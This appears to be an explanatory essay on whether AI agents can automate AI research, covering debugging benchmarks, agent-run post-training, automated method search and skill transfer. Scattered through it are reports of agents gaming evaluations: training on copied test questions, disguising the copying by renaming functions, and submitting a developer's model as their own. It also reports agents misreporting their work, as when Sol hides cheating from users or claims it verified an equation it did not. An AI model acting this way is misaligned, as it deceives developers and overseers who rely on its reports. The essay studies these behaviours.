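Codex also misjudged its own results. In its final report, it wrote that increasing the data and training steps "produced the main gains". By its own figures, the short first run produced 34 of the 46 additional correct answers, and the later scaling produced the other 12. A researcher who relied on the summary might spend the next week generating more data for little improvement.

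OpenAI gave a larger demonstration in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a loosely worded request to find the right settings, choose chips, start Luna's post-training and check that it was working. OpenAI's Jason Liu later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own training. He estimated that adapting them would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. The case shows that a model can start and check a large run, which is a different task from explaining why one failed.

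### OpenAI's test of 41 real bugs

The most direct evidence on diagnosis comes from OpenAI's Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, introduced with GPT-5.6. It tests whether a model can find and fix 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments. It also includes six auditing tasks, in which the model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or a bad environment that researchers had found in a real experiment. The model gets no hint about what to look for.

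OpenAI gives two reasons for testing this skill. Bugs waste computing power and delay the answer to a research question, so faster debugging could greatly speed up research. Debugging also involves searching through a lot of code and data but rarely requires new infrastructure, so OpenAI expects models to improve at it before they improve at other kinds of research.

The scores below combine the system card with OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), its launch announcement.

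| Model | Date of published score | Bugs solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest of three) | July 2026 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (middle) | July 2026 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (largest) | July 2026 | 68.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 78.05 |

Astra's score corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs, and Sol's to 28. Terra came within half a point of Sol at half the price per token, so good debugging doesn't always require a developer's most expensive model. New releases don't always improve on earlier ones either. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, smaller models that OpenAI added to the system card on 22 September, scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna.

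Astra remained below OpenAI's indicative threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines that level as roughly equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It said models still solve only some of the difficult bugs and that research debugging is "not fully solved".

Forty-one bugs is a small sample. If they were a random selection from all such bugs, a score of 32 would be consistent with a true success rate between about 63% and 88%. The four-bug difference between Astra and Sol could partly be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the larger rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra.

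### Why real debugging is harder

People had already found and fixed every bug in the test, so OpenAI has a reliable answer to grade against. But the test excludes bugs that nobody noticed, which are probably mostly silent ones, since a crash is hard to miss. A model could do very well on the 41 bugs and still overlook the faults that researchers overlook.

The test also reveals to the model that there is a bug to find. A developer with a disappointing run doesn't know whether it contains a bug or the idea behind it was poor. Suppose 20 of 100 disappointing runs contain a bug, and the model finds it in 78% of those cases, or about 16. If the model also reports a bug in a quarter of the 80 runs without one, it will raise 20 false alarms, and more than half of its diagnoses will be wrong. A test that includes only runs with real bugs can't measure how often a model raises false alarms.

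OpenAI's previous test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA), shows how much the choice of bugs matters. It consisted of 20 problems that had each held up a major project at the company for at least a day. The model received the code and the run's records and had to explain what had gone wrong. GPT-5.5 reportedly scored 1.7%. OpenAI said in the GPT-5.6 system card that it had replaced OPQA after a review found that some problems could not be solved under test conditions, which made the results hard to interpret.

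Impossible problems lower a score, but they can't explain the whole difference between 1.7% on OPQA and 50% on the new test. If GPT-5.5 could solve half of the solvable OPQA problems, its score would imply that fewer than one of the 20 was solvable. The solvable problems must have been much harder for the model than those on the new test, or the conditions much less favourable. Astra's 78% on these 41 bugs is a real achievement, but it doesn't mean that Astra could explain 78% of the problems that delay a major project.

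OpenAI wrote the test, ran it and graded the results. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run their detailed tests only on their own models, so readers often can't tell whether a score is good. He also says that many results can't be compared with those in earlier system cards because the methods have changed. The rise from 50% to 78% avoids most of this second problem because both scores come from the same test, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how Claude or Gemini would do on the same bugs.

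Even outside assessments depend partly on OpenAI's figures. METR (2026) concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. But Sol cheated so often that METR could not measure its time horizon reliably. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours with it counted as success. METR therefore based its judgement partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared.

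### Recognizing a skill that won't work elsewhere

The agent that traced the pivot-table failure to a time limit needed to understand graders, logs and controlled experiments, but not accounting. Most of the evidence that AI systems can diagnose failed runs comes from faults like this one, which look much the same in every field.

Recognizing that a model has learned a useless trick, such as typing in totals by hand, requires knowledge of the real job. Critics of the labour argument doubt that agents can acquire this knowledge in every field.

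A separate test of the real job can make up for some of the missing knowledge, because an agent can tell from a low score that something is wrong even if it doesn't understand why. But somebody who knows the job has to provide that test. In an unfamiliar workplace, the case that matters for the strong form of the question, such a test may not exist.

OpenAI's six auditing tasks come closest to testing this recognition, since some of them involve bad environments and the model doesn't know what to look for. We can tell little from the overall score about how Astra did on them, because it could have failed all six. It missed nine of the 41, and OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the six are among the 41 or additional to them.

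An audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, allows a more direct comparison between agents and people. According to NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, OpenAI had agents investigate the tasks for faults before human researchers made the final judgements. People were more likely than agents to identify broken tasks. The difference was largest for tests that check too little of the required work. People flagged this fault in 9.4% of tasks and agents in 4.1%, so agents caught fewer than half of the cases that people flagged. A model in training can exploit such tests, and agents missed many of them even though software is a familiar field for them.

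Agents that train other models can also overlook the problem in their own work. In another test from OpenAI's self-improvement suite, GPT-5.6 and earlier models sometimes tuned a small model too narrowly to the evaluation, which hurt the small model's performance.

Some evidence from biology points in the other direction. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench tests whether models can work out why a laboratory procedure failed. Scientists wrote its 156 questions from procedures they had carried out themselves. The procedures aren't available online, and the questions depend on hands-on experience. Astra scored 48%, while a biologist at the 80th percentile of a group of 12 experts scored 36%. So a model can have considerable diagnostic knowledge in a specialized field without having worked in it. However, each question describes the failed result, so the model doesn't have to detect the failure itself.

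Models recognize some exploits when they commit them. The GPT-5.6 system card summarizes an experiment in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. In its private reasoning, Sol often called its strategies cheating, but it played them down or omitted them in its summary for the user. Sol's reasoning therefore contained the information an auditor would need, at least for obvious shortcuts.

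A developer who relies on an agent's diagnosis needs the agent to report what it finds. In a case Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI, Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't. When challenged, Sol found that the script had simply inserted the expected answer. An agent investigating a failed run could conceal a fault in the same way, so a developer has reason to check even a convincing diagnosis by experiment.

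## Do the gains come from routine work or from new methods?

Clark's claim that AI advances mostly through routine engineering is partly about history, and researchers have tried to estimate how much different factors contributed to the progress people have already made. They have also given agents whole training projects, which makes it possible to examine how the agents raised their scores.

### Dividing the credit for past progress

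Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency the models lost. The innovations they tested accounted for a factor of less than 10. Based on other studies, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested accounted for another factor of less than 10. Multiplied together, these explain a factor of less than 100, which leaves a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

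Much of the missing factor depends on scale. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, an older network design, with different amounts of computing power, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with computing power. If, for illustration, an advantage doubled with every tenfold increase in computing power, a change that made a small test run twice as efficient would make a run 100,000 times larger 64 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to large models and accounted for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch to transformers.

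In that period, one invention mattered more than all the smaller improvements together. The result also suggests that automated research could miss such an invention. Agents mostly test ideas on small models because large runs are expensive, so an agent that came across the transformer might have measured only a modest improvement and dropped the idea.

Millidge attributes most of the gains to better training data. The main exceptions, reinforcement learning on checkable answers and an extra training stage before post-training, came into wide use after 2023, the last year Gundlach and colleagues studied. The two accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to. The transformer could have produced most of the gains in the decade to 2023, and data work most of the gains since, with every leading developer using some version of the transformer. Neither account shows how long data work can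 keep producing gains before another invention is needed.

Outsiders don't know enough about how OpenAI made its recent model GPT-6 Astra to credit the model's gains to routine work alone. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It credits the model to years of research in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. The training section of OpenAI's system card covers data and reinforcement learning but not architecture, so the model's architecture could be new or old.

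### Ten hours to train a model

Experiments with agents are easier to interpret, because researchers can read the code the agents wrote. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a small version of a post-training team's job. Each agent receives a base model that has only learned to predict text, a benchmark to improve it on, one H100 GPU and ten hours. It gets no starter code, data or settings, but it can search the web and use any training method. It may not train on the test questions, change the grader or submit a different model. A judge model checks for violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score.

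In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Google's Gemma-3-4B better at writing Python functions. It found a public dataset of coding exercises and wrote a filter to remove anything resembling the test. Its first training run used about 203,000 examples and timed out. After nearly six hours, that run had been 38% complete, with nine more hours to go. Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, and fixed an error caused by a missing file. The model, which had scored zero at the start, then solved 28.7% of the test problems it tried. A last run with up to 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The agent's own computing cost was $4.62, not counting the chip.

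A competent engineer would recognize every step of this. None of it involved a new idea about learning.

Rank and colleagues repeat the exercise with four base models and seven benchmarks. To combine the results, they average each benchmark over the four models and weight it as follows:

weight = 1 ÷ (human-made score − untrained score)

They then scale the weights to add up to 1. The human-made score comes from the developer's own post-trained release of the same base model. On the competition mathematics test AIME 2025, the untrained models average 1.7% and the human-made versions 29.2%, a gap of 27.5 points. On function calling, the scores are 1.5% and 85.0%, a gap of 83.5 points. The weights are about 0.23 for AIME and 0.07 for function calling, so a point on AIME counts about three times as much. Closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds the same amount to the total, about 6.2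 points.

With these weights, the untrained models score 7.5% overall and the human-made versions 51.1%. The best agent in the March 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%. Its share of the improvement that human teams achieved is

(23.2 − 7.5) ÷ (51.1 − 7.5) = 36%

Comparing 23.2 directly with 51.1 would give 45%, but that credits the agent with what the base models could do before it touched them.

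Even 36% is generous. GPQA is a multiple-choice science test, so random guessing should score 25%. The untrained models average 8.5% because they often fail to answer in the required form. Opus 4.6 raised this to 25.5%, which closes 61% of the gap to the human-made versions but is still no better than guessing. Function calling, where format also matters a great deal, contributed another 5.5 points. Together, the two tests account for about 60% of the agent's total gain.

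With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, the base models score 18.1% overall. Relative to that baseline, Opus 4.6 achieved only 15% of the improvement that humans did. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach around 30% fairly easily, just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

### How far the agents have come

Agents have since passed that mark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% two months later. A later version of *PostTrainBench*, for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports about 28% for the best agents. By November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had reported 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system introduced in that paper, a team of agents that all use GLM-5.2, scored highest, at 39.0%. The table shows the scores in per cent, averaged over the four base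 models.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Human-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
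| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Writing Python functions (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Weighted total | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |
| Share of the human improvement | 0 | 36 | 66 | 72 | 100 |

Formatting can explain less of the gain when it is measured from base models with worked examples in the prompt. By that measure, Sol still achieved 55% of the human improvement and TrainExplorer 63%. On school mathematics, TrainExplorer's models scored 78.5%, compared with 45% for base models given worked examples.

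The comparison with human teams is unfair in both directions. A developer's own post-training takes thousands of chip hours, and the agents had ten. But a developer has to produce one model that can chat, write code, reason and refuse dangerous requests, while an agent could focus on a single test score even if the model got worse at everything else. That helps explain why agents beat the developers on function calling as early as spring 2026. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on that test, where Google's own version scored 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version, which its developer, Hugging Face, had specifically trained to use tools.

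The agents remain furthest behind on competition mathematics and creative writing. TrainExplorer closed about a third of the gap in mathematics and half in writing. Rank and colleagues think matching the human-made models will probably take imitation of stronger models, reinforcement learning, or even new post-training methods. Imitation and reinforcement learning are established techniques, so the remaining gap doesn't prove that new methods are needed.

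### What the agents did to raise the scores

Rank and colleagues checked the training scripts for the methods the agents had chosen. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked answers. Apart from one attempt at training on preferences between answers, the only other method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and only Claude models used it. Sonnet 4.6 added GRPO in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%, always after supervised fine-tuning and with a simple check for the right answer.

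Within that one approach, Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training script per task, changing the data, the settings or the format each time. The agents treated the choice of method as settled and worked on everything else. In the spring 2026 results, the gains came from a narrow part of routine work.

This may reflect the test as much as the agents. Chen, Yang and colleagues argue in *Agent^2 RL-Bench* that supervised fine-tuning alone does well on existing benchmarks, so those benchmarks don't show whether agents can engineer reinforcement learning. Their own benchmark has six tasks, ranging from training on fixed data with simple scoring rules to training in which the model interacts with an environment. An agent with ten hours and one chip also has good reason to choose supervised fine-tuning, which is more predictable and takes less compute.

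*TrainExplorer* describes the narrowness as a fault and tries to correct it. An agent that begins with supervised fine-tuning tends to keep refining it, even when another method would suit the task better. Agents also change several things at once. If an agent adds worked reasoning to the data and changes how the examples are packed in the same run, a three-point rise doesn't show which change helped.

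TrainExplorer addresses the first problem by giving a planning agent a library of more than 300 research papers, which the agent uses to list candidate methods before any training starts. It addresses the second by changing only one component of an earlier experiment each time it runs a new one. One agent proposes the change, another writes the code, and a third compares the results and records a lesson. TrainExplorer switched to a different strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool. With the same underlying model, TrainExplorer scored 39.0% overall and Claude Code scored 31.7%.

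On the smallest base model, the researchers also removed each part in turn. The full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the library and 34.2% without the rule of changing one thing at a time. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the results cover only one base model, and earlier agents' scores often varied by two points or more between identical attempts. Still, the library, which let the agents read about methods other people had already published, had the larger effect. This is good evidence that better use of known techniques can still produce sizeable gains, and it shows how much the agents' progress draws on past human research.

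Other systems have achieved similar improvements by giving the agent know-how it lacked. GPT-5.4 scored 19.0% with OpenAI's coding tool and 26.9% with ready-made workflows in which people had written down good training practice. ANDES, a system that gives the agent a tool for generating training data, reached 33.4% with the model GLM-4.7. Rank and colleagues had found that the same model scored 7.5% in a general-purpose coding tool, no better than leaving the base models untrained. The two GLM-4.7 results come from different papers and the surrounding software differs, but such a large rise without a change of model is hard to attribute to anything except better engineering, mostly of data.

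All these systems improve the tools around an agent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) tries to make the model itself better at post-training. It generates many small post-training projects and records how agents carry them out, so that a model can train on the records. Supporters of the labour argument suggest much the same approach, teaching models to train models.

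### Gains that come from cheating

Some of the improvement came from breaking the rules rather than from routine work or new methods. When Rank and colleagues extended their tests to more agents, the judging model flagged 23 violations by five of them. Opus 4.6, the best agent, had the most, with 12 flags in 84 runs. It copied coding problems from the test into its own "synthetic" examples and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. MiniMax M2.5 repeated the whole GPQA test ten times in the training data. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own work.

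Runs that the judge flags count as no improvement, so only the runs it misses inflate an agent's score. The researchers acknowledge that the judge misses some runs and wrongly flags others.

One case is harder to classify. Opus 4.6 looked up, by number, the function-calling questions its model had got wrong and generated training data for exactly those failures. The agent in the TRACE experiments was also meant to diagnose failures and build practice for them, but Opus 4.6 did this with the questions that would later decide its score. A developer who wants agents to close capability gaps needs them to study failures closely, but doing so invalidates any measurement that uses the same tasks.

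### Searching for better training methods

In PostTrainBench, an agent could raise its score without improving on existing methods. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, directly asked models for better methods. The models started from working code and suggested improvements in plain language. An automated system then turned each idea into code, ran the experiment and reported the result.

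The researchers set two problems. The first was to improve on GRPO when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, within a fixed training time. The second was from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a given level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips.

The models had little trouble turning ideas into working experiments. On the speedrun problem, more than 90% of the ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran successfully when the same model wrote the code. The quality of the ideas varied far more, so the researchers searched in rounds of 50 or 80 ideas. In each round after the first, the model combined and varied ideas that had beaten the starting code, and proposed others that were deliberately different from earlier ones. As the search went on, more of the effort went into variations.

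Within ten rounds, accuracy on the mathematics problem rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, about the same as the 68.8% reached by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. Training time on the speedrun problem fell from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, a 1.8-fold speedup. Human competitors had cut it to 2.1 minutes by December 2025, a 17-fold speedup.

The winning recipes consisted mostly of familiar parts:

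| Problem | What changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Dropped two of GRPO's safeguards against large or outdated updates, and kept its comparison with the group average | known technique |
| Mathematics | Chose the settings precisely | tuning |
| Speedrun | Averaged the weights of successive checkpoints before testing | known technique |
| Speedrun | Adjusted the settings | tuning |
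| Speedrun | Made several changes to the network's architecture | known or new, not established |

The first change leaves something close to plain policy gradient, a method from the early 1990s. It alters the learning rule, so under a strict definition it is more than routine engineering. But Sonnet found it by removing parts from a newer algorithm, and the researchers present it as better only in this setup. Only the architectural changes might contain a new algorithm in the full sense. Si and colleagues did not try to judge how original the ideas were.

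The researchers had a model sort all the ideas into tuning, which only required changing an existing setting, and algorithmic ideas, which needed new code. The figures below are for the best idea of each kind. Higher accuracy and lower loss are better.

| Model and problem | Share of ideas that were tuning (%) | Best tuning idea | Best algorithmic idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, mathematics accuracy (%) | 5.0 | 50.2 | 60.0 |
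| Claude Sonnet 4.5, mathematics accuracy (%) | 41.1 | 69.4 | 67.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, mathematics accuracy (%) | 3.7 | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5, speedrun loss | 15.4 | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, speedrun loss | 31.3 | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, speedrun loss | 8.7 | 3.147 | 3.141 |

By this count, algorithmic ideas usually did best, although the overall winner in mathematics is classed as tuning. That label is misleading, because the winning recipe depended on removing parts of GRPO. DAPO's fixes were similarly hard to classify. Whether a change looks like tuning can depend on whether the code already has a setting for it.

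Algorithmic ideas were also riskier. On the speedrun problem, GPT-5's tuning ideas averaged a loss of 3.254, almost the same as the starting code's 3.255, while its algorithmic ideas averaged 3.894, far worse. A few of the algorithmic ideas did well enough to make up for the rest. An automated search can tolerate many bad ideas as long as each test takes little compute, and the tests in these experiments ran for a short time on one or eight chips. The search could tolerate far fewer failures if every test needed a frontier-scale run.

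The models did propose some ideas that researchers were pursuing at the same time. Without looking anything up, Sonnet 4.5 proposed rewarding a model for giving answers unlike the others in its group, and Opus 4.5 proposed mixing each word's immediate context into its representation before every attention layer. Both ideas resemble methods published within the previous three months. This suggests that models can do more than adjust settings. Rank and colleagues also cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with evolutionary search, as having made algorithmic discoveries.

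### Why the search levelled off

Sonnet's best recipe for mathematics appeared in round two, and hundreds of later ideas failed to beat it. GPT-5's results also levelled off early. Only Opus 4.5 kept improving, with its best speedrun result in round nine. Three models on two problems are too few to show that stronger models benefit from more rounds. If they do, the early levelling-off may be a limitation of 2025 models that later ones don't have.

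The gap to the human speedrun record suggests another explanation. Ten rounds of search by the models achieved far less in total than the human contestants, who had worked on the speedrun since 2024, sharing their code and building on each other's results. One of their advances was Muon, a new rule for updating a model's weights that later spread well beyond the contest. Muon came from a person working on small models, so small tests can reveal important inventions when their benefits show up early.

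Si and colleagues also tried to train a model to produce better ideas. They used ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-30B and scored each idea by the result of its experiment, giving zero when the code didn't run. The average score rose, from 0.253 to 0.343 on the mathematics problem, but the best score in each round did not.

As the model trained on the speedrun problem, it increasingly proposed one of two simple changes, which made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end. More ambitious ideas took longer to think through and more often failed to run, so the scoring discouraged them. Group-based training rewards a reliable average, but in research one success can make up for a thousand failures. Si and colleagues tried a few remedies, such as penalizing ideas that resembled each other, but stopped after seeing no clear benefit early on. They think a solution will probably need new algorithmic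 methods.

If they are right, developers could train agents in routine engineering with existing methods, but training agents to invent might itself require a new training method. The evidence comes from one fairly small model, and people don't train the strongest models on one research problem at a time. Broader training may avoid the collapse.

### Known results and open questions

Agents do increasingly well when someone has already shown that a result is possible. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, asks agents to rebuild biological AI models from the papers that describe them. According to OpenAI, a version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance across six such tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A March 2026 survey by Rank and colleagues reports that agents had won the equivalent of a medal in up to 47% of the 75 past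 data-science competitions in MLE-bench. The survey also cites a 2025 test based on the nanoGPT speedrun, in which agents given hints about the human improvements recovered only 46% of the speed-up.

The largest reported gains come from making existing training code faster. In an Anthropic test where Claude has to speed up the training of a small language model, the speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. Such a gain is worth a lot of money on expensive hardware. But the model still needs as many examples as before, so the result is little evidence about sample efficiency. Large training runs also have much less room for improvement, because specialists have already optimized them.

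The results get weaker as the task leaves more to the agent. InnovatorBench, a 2025 benchmark of 20 research tasks, ranges from preparing data to designing the loss and reward functions that a model learns from. Leading models showed promise on tasks that mainly involved writing code, but struggled with the more delicate algorithmic ones. The agents were also impatient, managed their computing resources badly and relied on standard templates. Those models are now several generations old, but *TrainExplorer* reported the same problem with templates a year later.

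Kirgis and colleagues tested newer agents in July 2026 on research that had no target score. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers whose projects they worked on rejected the resulting papers. An agent in PostTrainBench learns within minutes whether its last change helped. With a research paper, however, an expert has to be convinced that the question was worth asking and that the experiments answer it, and no one has yet written a grader for this that a model couldn't learn to exploit.

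## Do skills trained one at a time add up to general ability?

An agent in PostTrainBench could raise a model's score on one test while making the model worse at everything else. A developer that closes one capability gap after another has to avoid that. Whether routine work can replace a better learning algorithm depends on how each round of training affects the skills it doesn't target.

### Three possible outcomes

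Suppose a developer has trained a model on ten thousand kinds of office task. A customer then asks it to run a small ferry company's booking system, and nobody has built a training environment for that job.

If all that practice has produced broad transfer, the model can handle the ferry company's work. It applies habits that work in almost any software, such as checking a record before changing it, and learns the company's own rules as it goes. Amodei expects varied reinforcement learning to produce something like this. Such transfer would make the strong form of the claim true, because developers would need more environments but no new algorithm.

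The model might instead fail at the ferry company until the developer builds a ferry environment, and then do well. In that case, the developer could make the model good at any particular skill but could never cover them all. Each gap would close once somebody worked on it, so no single failure would look like a limit. But the gaps would never run out, partly because jobs combine skills. A thousand skills make about 166 million sets of three, and a model that has practised three skills separately may still need to practise using them together. Routine work would then achieve the weak form of the claim but not the strong one. Building a model that could learn the ferry job from a few days' experience would still require a new algorithm, unless agents could build the ferry environment quickly and without help.

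Under delegation, the developer trains a specialist for each skill, and a general model passes work to them. TRACE does this on a small scale, with one adapter for each missing ability. Separate specialists can't overwrite one another's skills, but the general model has to choose the right specialist, describe the job accurately and detect bad results. If it gets each handover right 97% of the time, a job with ten handovers goes right only 74% of the time. Each new skill also still has to be learned, and the ferry company has no specialist yet.

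### What practice in one environment does elsewhere

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that "generalization" can mean transfer to a similar task or to a very different one. A model trained to shop on Amazon may also do well on eBay, or it may get better at mathematics. Much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes concerns similar tasks, but the strong form of the claim needs evidence of transfer to very different ones.

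In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds. They trained models from the Qwen2.5 family in one of five simulated environments and then tested them in all five. Skills carried over well within an environment. After practising only easy shopping tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 17.4% to 77.5% on hard ones. The table shows how the same model did across environments, with scores out of 100.

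| Trained in | Online shop | Web search | Crafting game | Household | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| Online shop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| Web search | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| Crafting game | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| Household | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| Grid world | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

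On average, the model gained 41 points in the environment where it practised and 3.4 points in the others, or about a twelfth as much. Fifteen of the 20 scores in unfamiliar environments rose and five fell.

The largest gain was in shopping after practice at web search, plausibly because both tasks reward short, specific queries. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box. The largest loss was also in shopping, where the score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after practice in the grid world. The grid world lists the allowed actions at every turn, and the model may have come to depend on that list, which the shop doesn't provide.

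Liu and colleagues got worse results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used four environments, which were the same shop and household, a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, and a simulated science laboratory. They first gave the model some ability in all four by having it imitate worked examples, then trained it in one environment at a time. Its score in the trained environment rose by 20 to 61 points. All 12 of its scores in the other environments fell, by four or five points on average.

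The studies' results conflict even for the same pair of environments. Household practice raised the Qwen model's shopping score from 28.6 to 34.3, but it cut the score of a Llama model trained without the worked examples from 34.4% to less than half that. The Llama model had only 20 training steps of shopping practice, so it may have lost the skill easily because it had barely learned it. The difference in base models could also explain the result.

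Training in realistic environments didn't preserve other skills better. The laboratory resembles the household far more than it resembles Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, yet the Llama model kept more of its laboratory skill after practising Sokoban than after practising household tasks. Liu and colleagues suspect that training environments help more when they show a lot of information on each screen and require long plans. They tested part of this idea by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that a monitor in the kitchen was showing a shopping page. Average performance in unfamiliar environments improved in all six comparisons. After Sokoban training, the shopping score was 24.8% with the added text and 15.0% without it, so the text recovered about half of what the model had lost. Adding distracting text is routine engineering, so routine work can reduce some failures of transfer.

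### More environments, and more different ones

Amodei's view concerns training in thousands of environments, so practice in a single one is a harsh test of it. Wang and colleagues' results give his view limited support, since ten generated environments did harm and 526 helped more than 100. In *EnvFactory* (2026), three Qwen3 models likewise got better at multi-step function calling each time the number of environments rose, from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The second increase helped less than the first, which the paper interprets as a sign of diminishing returns, but it added only ten environments rather than 25, so a smaller gain was likely anyway.

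In both experiments the models practised using software tools and were then tested on that skill. Even with training and tests this similar, the improvement was uneven. The smallest model trained by Wang and colleagues gained almost ten points on function calling overall, but its score on the multi-step part fell from 39.4% to 38.0%.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) tests for transfer between less similar skills. One copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems, and another trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four kinds of programming environment. The second copy did better on mathematics tests, which neither had practised for. This is encouraging for broad transfer, but the two sets of problems differed in source as well as variety, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

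Transfer also seems to depend on a model's pre-training data. A survey, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), reports that training in mathematics, code and science carries over well, whereas abstract logic benefits very little from training in other fields. It attributes the difference to how much text on each subject was in the pre-training data. If that is right, reinforcement learning partly brings out knowledge already in the model. Transfer would then be weakest where people have written little down, as in many workplaces.

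The number of training environments can also be a misleading measure of their variety. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) criticizes researchers for using the same term, "environment scaling", for collecting more attempts at the same tasks, writing more tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with different rules. It argues that the performance of agents trained in fixed worlds often collapses when the rules change. Five hundred online shops with different stock might teach a model little more than one set of rules.

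All the models in these experiments have 14 billion weights or fewer. Skills may transfer much more in larger models trained in thousands of environments, but only the leading labs could run that experiment. In the public evidence, training carries over to similar software and only occasionally further. This fits the view that training can add any given skill but not every skill better than it fits broad transfer.

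### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

Frontier models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest a more optimistic answer. The ARC Prize Foundation built this benchmark from 135 small games with no instructions or stated goal. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and must discover what the few possible actions do and what counts as winning. For every game, at least two of ten people finished all the levels on their first encounter with it.

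The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), scores each level by how many actions the model needs compared with a strong human player:

level score = (human's actions ÷ model's actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that doesn't finish gets nothing. A model that beats the human can get a small bonus. Later levels count for more, so finishing only the first level of a five-level game at human speed earns 6.7% for the game.

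When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard test software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's way of managing the conversation.

In a run with OpenAI's context management, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This counts against the claim that models need far more experience than people do. Astra had its training to draw on, as the human players had a lifetime of experience, but it learned from less experience once the game started. The games are a narrow test of this, because each has fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize says they don't capture the open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

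### From 62.7% to 99.9% with the same model

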